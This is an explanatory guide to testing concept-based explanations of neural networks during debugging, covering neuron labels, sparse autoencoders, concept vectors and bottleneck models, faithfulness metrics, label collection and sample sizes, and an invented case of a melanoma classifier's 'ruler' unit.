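# How to Check Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks When Debugging Models

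## What a concept-based explanation says about a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or the next word, through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer uses to compute its own. Training adjusts the weights in this arithmetic until the outputs are right often enough. In most networks, nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers computed between the input and the output.

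A concept-based explanation ties part of a network's computation to something a person can name, such as an object, a texture or a topic. Examples are "This neuron detects airplanes" and "The model graded this knee as severely arthritic because of a bone spur". Engineers use these explanations when debugging to find out why a model fails and then correct it, which only works if the explanations are true.

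### Units and activations

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" to mean any part of a network that gives one number per input and can have its own meaning. The simplest unit is a single neuron, but a unit can also be a channel of an image network (one filter that slides across the picture) or a direction in a layer's activation space, which amounts to a weighted sum of neurons. The number a unit gives for an input is its activation on that input.

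Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and runways. The training data had no label for airplanes, but one channel, unit 150, gave much higher activations on airplanes than on other things. The researchers turned it into a crude detector that answers "airplane" if the unit's peak activation anywhere in the picture exceeds 23.4. On a separate collection of object photographs, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The label "airplane" therefore fits unit 150 well, though not perfectly.

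### Why concepts as well as highlighted pixels

A common alternative is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels or words to which the output is most sensitive. It shows where the important part of the input is, but not what about that part matters. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the cause could be the wing's colour, its shape or the sky behind the feathers.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add two practical complaints about saliency maps. Each map covers a single picture, so somebody has to look through many of them before concluding anything about a whole class. The user also cannot choose which concept the map picks up. With concepts, an analyst can test whether stripes raise the score for "zebra" and get one answer for all zebra pictures. But someone has to supply or name the concepts, and can get the names wrong.

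### The forms an explanation takes

The simplest concept-based explanation is a text label on a neuron. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) produces these labels using a large set of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the method finds the image regions with the highest activations, measures how much they overlap with the regions marked for each concept, and labels the neuron with the best-matching concept. If a neuron detects something that has no label in the image set, the method cannot find the right label.

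Neurons are often awkward things to label, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts and one concept may be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. If $v$ is the list of activations in the layer, the SAE computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}v + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

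where training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat{v}$ comes close to $v$. The list $a$ is longer than $v$, but the function $\sigma$ and a penalty during training keep most of its entries at zero on any one input. Each entry is the activation of one feature, so each feature counts as a unit. The features arrive without names. The usual practice, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), is to write a label from the texts that activate the feature most.

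To build a concept activation vector (CAV), the analyst starts from a concept instead of a unit and collects examples of it, such as striped things, along with a set of random images. The analyst runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer. The CAV is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in one test. A CAV is named after its example set, but Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that a CAV labelled "striped" may also encode "red".

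An explanation can also rank concepts by their importance to a prediction or a class. For "fire engine", red ranks high. One way to produce the ranking is to take a CAV for each concept and measure how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in its direction. The analyst can choose the concepts, or an algorithm can extract candidates from the activations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews the latter approach.

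A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in, whereas the forms so far describe a network that is already trained. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two parts. The first, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, predicts named concepts from the input, and the second, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$, computes the output only from those predictions. For knee x-rays they used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that value and see how the predicted grade changes. In their tests, the best bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, with slightly lower error on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441) and slightly higher error on bird species (19.9% against 17.5%). Training a CBM requires data labelled with the concepts, which many tasks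 lack.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Any of these explanations can contain up to three different claims. Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation on input $x$, $r(x)$ the activations in the rest of its layer, and $F$ the function computed by the later layers, so the output is $F(a(x), r(x))$.

- The input claim is about which inputs activate the unit. It describes the step from $x$ to $a(x)$.
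- The output claim is about whether the unit affects the output. It describes how $F(z, r(x))$ changes when somebody replaces the activation with another number $z$.
- The completeness claim is about a whole list of concepts. It holds if the units behind the listed concepts are enough to account for the output, at least approximately.

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "ski resort" from three units, as $s = 3a_1 + 0a_2 + 2a_3$.

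| Unit | Label | What activates it | Weight in the score | Input claim | Output claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snow | snow | 3 | true | true |
| 2 | trees | trees | 0 | true | false |
| 3 | mountains | any steep outline, roofs included | 2 | false | true |

Both labels in the list "snow, trees" are correct, but the list is incomplete because it leaves out unit 3. The list "snow, mountains" is complete because it covers both units that determine the score, but one of its labels is wrong. Someone debugging the network who trusts that label will not understand why a street of steep roofs scores as a ski resort.

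Real networks show the same separations. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features in Google's Gemma-2 language models on both input and output. They listed the words that each feature's weights favour in the output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating words that appear on this list, and the output score measures how much more likely words from the list become when the feature is amplified. One feature responded to the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A second feature favoured "hair" in the output and had an output score of 0.81, but its input score was zero. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In a sample of 100 features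 per layer, few scored high on both measures. Features in the early layers tended to track the input, and features in the last third of the layers tended to drive the output.

A debugger can learn little about a unit's effect from an input claim, even one that is right about the unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. They also found that the inputs behind its lower activations are often quite different, so labels written from the top examples alone don't describe them.

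The scene classifier studied by Bau, Zhu and colleagues can be used to test the completeness claim. The four units in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting all four to zero cut the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, so the output claim holds for the group. The completeness claim fails because 64.0% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so something outside the four units must also contribute. With the 20 most important units set to zero, accuracy fell to 53.5%. With only those 20 of the layer's 512 units kept, it was 77.7%. Those 20 units therefore come close to fully accounting for the network's accuracy on this class, though not necessarily for its prediction on each picture.

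A claim that a unit matters to the network's output is also incomplete unless it specifies which output. Removing the same 20 units barely changed accuracy over all 365 scenes (53.3% before, 52.6% after).

### Where a wrong explanation does damage

Debugging has five stages: noticing a failure, forming a hypothesis about its cause, confirming the hypothesis, repairing the model, and retesting it.

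Kim and colleagues describe a case that covers the beginning of this sequence. A model graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can destroy sight, on a scale from 0 to 4. The failure was that it often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). Their concept scores then showed that aneurysms, which a doctor would take as a sign of a higher level, had relatively high importance for level 1. This was the hypothesis, and it fits the error well. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at that level. Nobody carried out or tested this repair, so the case cannot show that the explanation was right.

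A wrong explanation does little harm as a hypothesis, provided that a real test follows. It does more harm once a team accepts it, because the team stops looking for other causes. The harm depends on which claim was false. In the invented ski-resort model, a team that believes the label "mountains" will collect more photographs of mountains without ski lifts, and the steep roofs will go on causing errors. A team that removes the tree unit will see no change, so the mistake is at least visible. A false completeness claim is the hardest case. The team suppresses the snow unit and accuracy on the known failures improves, but the model still relies on steep outlines that nobody listed.

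Retesting catches such mistakes only if the test data can expose them. Koh and colleagues note that a model can score high on concept accuracy on a skewed validation set even if it has learned a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the data but for a reason that doesn't hold in use. If every photograph of snow in the test set also contains a mountain, no score on that set can show whether the model is detecting the snow or the mountain.

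### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. People often judge explanations by their plausibility, but an explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing in its training connects those reasons to the model's decision.

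Plausibility is poor evidence because readers judge an explanation against what they know about the task, without reference to what the model computes. "It relied on the snow" sounds right for any ski-resort classifier, including one that relies on a photographer's watermark. Relying on plausibility is especially risky when debugging, because the model is already known to fail, and the cause of a failure is often something no sensible person would use. Koh and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model uses from what is true in the world. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but a model can still use it to predict arthritis, and an explanation that cites swelling would then describe the model correctly, even though it would be medically odd.

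People's confidence in their reading of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to work out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much each of the two mattered to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment tested saliency maps, not concept labels, but I see no obvious reason why people would be less likely to over-trust a one-word label.

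Someone debugging a model needs a check that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition, because a check that cannot refute an explanation would pass almost any explanation. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which saliency maps from networks with random weights looked similar to maps from trained networks. If a map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, it is not evidence of what the network has learned, even if the map looks sensible.

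Even a check that an explanation can fail measures faithfulness only indirectly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

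## Choosing a check from the decision it must support

The tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and the best way to choose between them is usually by the decision that depends on the result. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability research should be judged in much the same way, by the decisions it makes possible. They count a decision only if people would not have taken it without the finding. So an explanation needs no check if the engineer would do the same thing whether it was true or false. Otherwise, the engineer can list the possible actions and write down what must be true for each to work.

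### An invented case: the "ruler" unit

Suppose a hospital uses a network that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network gives high scores to too many harmless moles. An engineer finds a unit that an automatic tool has labelled "ruler", and notices that many of the misjudged photographs show a small ruler beside the mole. The engineer can suppress the unit, relabel the training data or do nothing. This example and its numbers are invented.

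The engineer's suspicion that the network relies on rulers is realistic. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a very rough count for photographs from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions. Some sort of measure appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often want a size reference for a lesion they believe is cancerous. With those shares, the presence of a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 13/5 = 2.6, so a network can reduce its training error by detecting rulers, and the networks in that paper did learn to use them. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) found channels that activate on rulers, but cautions that this does not establish a causal relation between the channels and the output. The engineer likewise has a plausible input claim, that the network detects rulers,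 but no evidence yet for an output claim, that detecting them affects its predictions.

Suppressing the unit means holding its activation at zero on every photograph. This removes the false alarms if the unit raises the melanoma score on the misjudged photographs and no other unit carries the same information to the score. The unit must also have little other use, such as detecting the straight edge of a real lesion, or suppressing it may cause new errors. If suppression removes the false alarms and harms nothing else, it works even if the label "ruler" is wrong. The label mainly helps the engineer decide which photographs to examine for side effects.

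Relabelling here means marking which training photographs contain a ruler, using the marks to make rulers equally common among cancers and harmless moles, and training the network again. Retraining can change every unit, so this unit's label hardly matters. The fix depends on whether the network relies on rulers in any way, whether it learned to do so from the imbalance in the data, and whether the marks are accurate. If the fault is wrong diagnoses on the ruler photographs, someone has to correct the diagnoses instead.

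Accurate marks can be hard to get. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used set of dermatology concept labels. Within the same disease, the labels recorded redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. A model trained on the labels reproduced this pattern on new images, so checking the labels against such a model might not reveal the omissions. If the hospital's annotators missed rulers mainly in one group of patients, balancing the data would not fully fix the problem.

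Doing nothing is right only if rulers change the score too little to matter. This is a claim about the whole network, and an experiment on one unit cannot establish it. Suppose the score is

$$s = 4\ell + 2\max(a_1, a_2),$$

where $\ell$ is the evidence from the lesion, $a_1$ is the activation of the "ruler" unit and $a_2$ belongs to another unit that also detects rulers but has no label. Both activations are 1 when a ruler is present and 0 otherwise. Setting $a_1$ to zero leaves the score unchanged, but taking the ruler out of the photograph lowers it by 2. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, warn about this kind of inference: an ablation with no effect can mean that several parts of the network share the information. To justify doing nothing, the engineer has to change the photograph and compare the scores.

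### From decision to check

An engineer can use the same reasoning to choose a check for each main debugging decision. The effort estimates below are rough and relative, and assume the engineer already has concept labels.

| Decision | Claim it rests on | Check | Data and access | Relative cost | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate rulers further | Input: the unit activates on rulers and little else | Compare activations with ruler labels | Labelled images; activations | Low | The unit has no effect on the score, or detects something that always accompanies rulers |
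| Suppress the unit | Output: the unit raises the score on the failing images | Ablate the unit and compare scores and accuracy | Failing and ordinary images; ability to change activations | Low to medium | A second unit with the same information; harm to kinds of image absent from the test |
| Relabel, balance and retrain | The network uses rulers by some route, and the training data reward this | Add or remove rulers and compare scores; count rulers per diagnosis | Edited image pairs; labelled training data; outputs | Medium, plus retraining | Score changes caused by the editing; consistent mistakes in the labels |
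| Do nothing | Rulers change the score too little to matter | Compare edited pairs, and error rates with and without rulers | Images like those in use; outputs | Medium | Rulers, cameras or patients unlike those in the test |
| Stop looking for other causes | Completeness: the listed concepts account for the output | Keep only the units behind the listed concepts and measure what remains of the output | Labels for every concept; ability to change activations | High | A cause that never varies in the test images |
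| Put the repaired model into use | The fault is gone and nothing important is worse | Retest on fresh images, group by group | New labelled images; outputs | Medium to high | Failures in groups that nobody separated |

Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations. Someone who can only send images to a model on another company's server is therefore limited to checks that need only the model's outputs.

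Making labels from scratch can take more work than any of the checks, but much of that work has already been done for rulers. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) provides hand-made annotations of seven artefacts, including rulers, for two skin-lesion datasets. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) identifies 3,445 cases of ruler marks in the ISIC 2019 collection and supplies a mask for each. A neural network drew those masks, so an engineer should check a sample before relying on them.

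How the engineer runs a check also affects which errors it misses. A common way to test a label is to show people only the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, so it cannot distinguish the right label from one that is too general. For example, "object beside the lesion" would pass as easily as the correct label, "ruler".

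### Why accepted criteria can disagree

Researchers have proposed several formulas for faithfulness, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to three choices in any evaluation:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator sets against the original input.
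- The assessment is the rule for deciding which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation is the way the evaluator combines the results into one number.

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving every input feature an importance number, and a rationale explains it by picking out a subset $R$ of the features. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the prediction. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the importance numbers predict when the input changes and the actual change. Sufficiency is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, where $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$. Comprehensiveness is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features. Low values are good for infidelity and sufficiency, and high values are good for comprehensiveness.

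Their worked example has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation's rationale is its two highest-ranked features.

| Explanation | Importance numbers | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
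| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one criterion. B beats C on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone keep a score of 7, while features 3 and 4 keep 6. C beats B on comprehensiveness because deleting features 3 and 4 leaves features 1 and 2, which are worth 1 point without the others. A predicts every single-feature change exactly, but its top two features are worth almost nothing on their own. The rankings differ because the features interact, not because of measurement error.

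Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful does not specify what they mean, and that this has to be decided from how they will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. This ranking makes sense for dividing up responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix.

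Shanklin and colleagues cover only feature attributions and rationales, and they leave out evaluations that alter the model itself. Applying their analysis to concepts therefore extends it to comparisons that change activations as well as inputs. In the ruler case, a test modelled on comprehensiveness removes the ruler unit, while one modelled on sufficiency keeps the unit and removes the rest of its layer. The decision to suppress the unit depends on the effect of removing it, which the first test measures. The unit would probably do badly on the second test even if suppressing it eliminated every false alarm, because a ruler detector could hardly support a melanoma score by itself.

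The choice of photographs to average over also matters. Suppose suppression lowers the melanoma probability by 0.2 on photographs of harmless moles with rulers and has no effect on other photographs. If rulers appear in 5% of the photographs of harmless moles, the average drop across all harmless-mole photographs is only 0.01. The engineer should average over the photographs with rulers and check the others separately for harm.

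### Reliability and validity

A score can also mislead because of how somebody measured it. Measurement theory, which grew up in fields such as psychology and education, separates two requirements. A score is reliable if it repeats, and valid if it measures the claim in question. Random error reduces reliability. If $X$ is the observed score and $T$ the true one, reliability is

$$\rho^2_{X,T} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

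the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between concepts. Systematic error reduces validity, and repeating the measurement does not reveal it.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows a theory in which validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. For example, the result of ablating the ruler unit can be valid evidence about suppressing the unit but poor evidence for leaving the network alone.

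*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of measurement theory to concept explanations. The researchers sampled 100 neurons and 100 sparse-autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and computed several scores for each. The faithfulness scores recorded how the output changed when they removed a concept or nudged the activations towards it. The readability scores estimated how coherent the words associated with a concept are. The researchers then tested each score by repeating the measurement and by comparing results across subsets of the data, and required a value of at least 0.9 on both tests.

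Four measures failed. One, a readability score in which a language model guesses activations from a written label, was not repeatable enough. It was also expensive, at around $1 per concept, or about $10,000 for 10,000 features. The other three gave inconsistent results across subsets of the data.

Among the measures that passed, the faithfulness scores correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0 to 0.3 with readability. A concept that is easy to read may therefore matter little to the output. The correlation of 0.5 is harder to interpret. In measurement theory, agreement between scores is evidence that they measure the same thing, but removing a concept and nudging it may test different claims. If so, one should expect moderate agreement. Most of these results come from one layer of a very small model, although the researchers report consistent findings in other layers and in GPT-2.

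Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show a validity failure in a skin-lesion experiment. They trained a classifier on photographs without a microscope artefact, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then inserted the artefact into a growing share of the melanoma photographs used for the audit. A linear probe, which tests whether a simple classifier can predict a concept from a layer's activations, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, with the figure rising as the artefact became more correlated with melanoma in the audit images. The researchers' own method, which accounts for such correlations, gave it less than 1%. Rerunning the probe on the same images would not have exposed the mistake, because the correlation in those images caused it.

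### What to run first, and when to stop

Quick checks that can rule out an action should come first. Suppose each of several checks takes time $t$ and has probability $p$ of ending the inquiry, independently of the others. Running them in increasing order of $t/p$ minimizes the expected total time. For example, suppose comparing error rates with and without rulers takes one hour and has a 30% chance of settling the matter, while editing photographs takes eight hours and has a 60% chance. Starting with the error rates takes $1 + 0.7 \times 8 = 6.6$ hours on average, while starting with the photographs takes $8 + 0.4 \times 1 = 8.4$ hours. The probabilities are guesses, but the differences in time are often large enough to decide the order anyway.

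For the hospital, this suggests starting with error rates, then comparing the unit's activations with the ruler labels, and then ablating the unit. If the engineer is considering retraining or doing nothing, the next step is to test the model on edited photographs. If the label fits but ablation has no effect, these photographs can also show whether rulers affect the score other than through this unit. The completeness test can wait until someone wants to claim there is no other cause.

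The engineer can stop checking when no likely result of the next check would change the action. If suppressing the unit removes the false alarms on fresh photographs without worsening results for any group of patients, the engineer doesn't need to settle whether the unit detects rulers or strips of measuring tape. Suppression is also easy to undo, so it requires less evidence. Retraining takes more work and can change behaviour throughout the network, so it makes sense to test edited photographs first. If many kinds of ruler barely change the score, the engineer can leave the unit alone, even if its label is perfectly accurate, and look for another cause of the false alarms.

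## Collecting test inputs and concept labels

Before the hospital's engineer can compare the unit's activations with ruler labels, someone has to choose the photographs and record which ones contain a ruler. Mistakes in either step carry through to every later check. If the photographs include no rulers, or the labels miss them, the engineer can't make up for it by changing the formula used in the comparison.

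### Which inputs to test on

The same neuron can get different labels from different collections of inputs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene classifier twice, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. In both collections, people have marked objects and their parts. Of the 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. Neither label fitted closely, with overlap scores of 0.069 and 0.171 on a scale from 0 to 1.

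Concept activation vectors also differed between the two collections. Across 32 concepts, their average cosine similarity was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in a figure), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet within their own collection, the vectors separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well. The researchers suspect that the different mixes of images caused the differences. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20K ones, and only the Pascal explanation of "cornfield" gave weight to dogs.

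Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already found this problem in text, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something.

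Two annotators then read sets of ten top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, mixed with sets of random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random ones. But the patterns varied by corpus, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Random directions in activation space produced patterns 82% of the time, about as often as neurons did. One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence for a label, unless random directions in the same layer produce fewer patterns.

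Later work has reduced both problems. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its test texts from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, consistent behaviour is more meaningful across such a mixture, but a neuron could still mislead if it activated most strongly in only one kind of text. For images, Ramaswamy and colleagues advised using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, and noted that few collections with concept labels existed. Labelling models and image generators have since let researchers test on almost any collection.

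For debugging, it makes sense to test on both photographs like the training data and photographs the hospital takes now, and to score the two sets separately, because the engineer has to decide what to do about the hospital's current photographs. If the label "ruler" fits the unit on a public archive but not on the hospital's own photographs, the archive result is not a reason to suppress the unit.

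### Could the network have learned the concept?

The choice of dataset also limits which concepts can appear in an explanation. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network recognizes toilets and uses them to recognize bathrooms, which would be odd if toilets were harder to learn than bathrooms. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each concept from an image network's features. They scored the classifiers with normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, adjusted so that scores for rare and common concepts can be compared.

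The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20K and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" scored 39.9%, 18.8% and 11.1%.

These comparisons put the concepts at some disadvantage, because the class scores come from networks trained in full on the classes, whereas the concept scores come from simple classifiers on top of features learned for another task. But the test takes little compute to run on the layer in question. If a classifier trained on plenty of accurate ruler labels cannot predict rulers from that layer, the engineer should doubt that any unit in it is a ruler detector. Success doesn't show that the network uses rulers, and Ramaswamy and colleagues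 treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient.

### How many inputs

If rulers appear in 1% of photographs and the engineer draws $n$ photographs at random, the chance that at least one shows a ruler is $1 - 0.99^n$, which first exceeds 95% at $n = 299$.

One ruler is far too few to judge a label. Suppose the engineer wants to know the unit's precision, the share of ruler photographs that activate it, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. In the worst case this takes

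$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

ruler photographs, or about 9,600 random photographs. Getting within 5 points takes about 38,400.

A cheaper method is to search the archive for 100 photographs with rulers and add 100 without. This gives a fair estimate of precision if the rulers are typical, but it can badly distort recall, the share of activating photographs that contain a ruler. Let $\pi$ be the share of photographs with rulers, $P$ the precision and $f$ the share of other photographs that activate the unit. Then

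$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi P}{\pi P + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, recall is 99% in the balanced set, where $\pi = 0.5$. In the full archive, where $\pi = 0.01$, recall is 48%, so more than half of the photographs that activate the unit have no ruler. The engineer can correct for this by putting the true $\pi$ into the formula, but she also needs a good estimate of $f$. If none of the 100 ordinary photographs activates the unit, $f$ could be as high as 3%, which would reduce recall in the archive to 23%. The test therefore needs many more photographs without rulers than with them.

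### Labels from people

Human labels are the usual reference, but people miss many concepts, especially when the list is long. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants marked which concepts from a list appeared in a photograph, then used an explanation based on those concepts to guess the network's output. Another group saw example images instead of concepts.

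| Concepts on the list | Median time per image | Concepts present that people found | Output guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

When asked how long an explanation should be, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend an upper limit of 32, although recognition had already dropped at 16. This limit is based partly on the preferences of people with little experience of machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that someone debugging a model may accept a longer list in return for accuracy. The drop in recognition matters more for collecting labels, since raters who look for one concept at a time should miss fewer cases than raters with a checklist of 32.

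Even when raters label one concept at a time, label noise is a serious problem if the concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated that Mechanical Turk raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose a rater with that error rate checks 10,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a ruler. The rater correctly marks 77 photographs as containing a ruler and wrongly marks 2,277 others, so only about 3% of the marks are right. A majority vote among three raters raises this to only about 6%, even if their mistakes are independent.

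Careful raters agree with each other much more. When three of the researchers labelled a sample themselves, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, compared with 0.40 among the paid raters. For a single unit, a few hours of an expert's time may be more useful than thousands of cheap ratings. But adding raters won't help if they all make the same mistake, as the annotators who under-recorded redness on dark skin may have done.

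### Labels from another model

A model can label far more images than people can. SigLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, scores how well a phrase fits an image, and engineers can use those scores as concept labels. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, an evaluation using only SigLIP had only about 15% more error than the paper's human study. The researchers found that the model's labels alone worked best when there were fewer than about 100 human ratings per explanation. A mixture of model and human labels worked best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best beyond that.

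Those thresholds come from everyday photographs labelled with ImageNet classes, such as kinds of animal. SigLIP may do much worse on skin-lesion photographs, so the engineer should first compare its answers with careful human labels for a few hundred of them, including plenty that show rulers. SigLIP will also tend to repeat the same mistake on similar photographs, which makes its errors harder to notice than random human ones.

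### Inputs generated from the concept's name

Instead of looking for the concept in existing images, an engineer can create images of it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a test with three steps:

1. Give the unit's label to a text-to-image model as a prompt and generate a set of pictures.
2. Record the unit's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
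3. Compare the two sets of activations.

One of their scores is the AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph does. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the control activations and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ the generated ones,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5. The researchers tested the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each stands for a class. For the image network ResNet18, correct labels averaged 0.98 and random labels 0.47. Generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the difference was small. *LINE* (2026), a more recent method for naming neurons, still uses CoSy for its evaluation.

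The method treats every control photograph as a negative, even if it shows the concept, because the control set has no labels. This weakness favours labels that are too narrow. For example, suppose a unit activates on all dogs and nothing else, and 10% of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures for the label "dog" score higher than the 90% of controls without dogs and tie on average with the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.95. Generated pictures for "poodle" also get 0.95, because every poodle is a dog. The label "animal" gets only 0.70 if half of the generated animals are dogs.

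The test therefore penalizes a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. With full labels on the control set, the engineer would see the unit activating on terriers and spaniels, which "poodle" doesn't cover. "Poodle" can even score higher than "dog" if its generated pictures are more typical of what the unit detects. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests, covered in the next section, to find out which metrics can detect labels that are too narrow or too broad.

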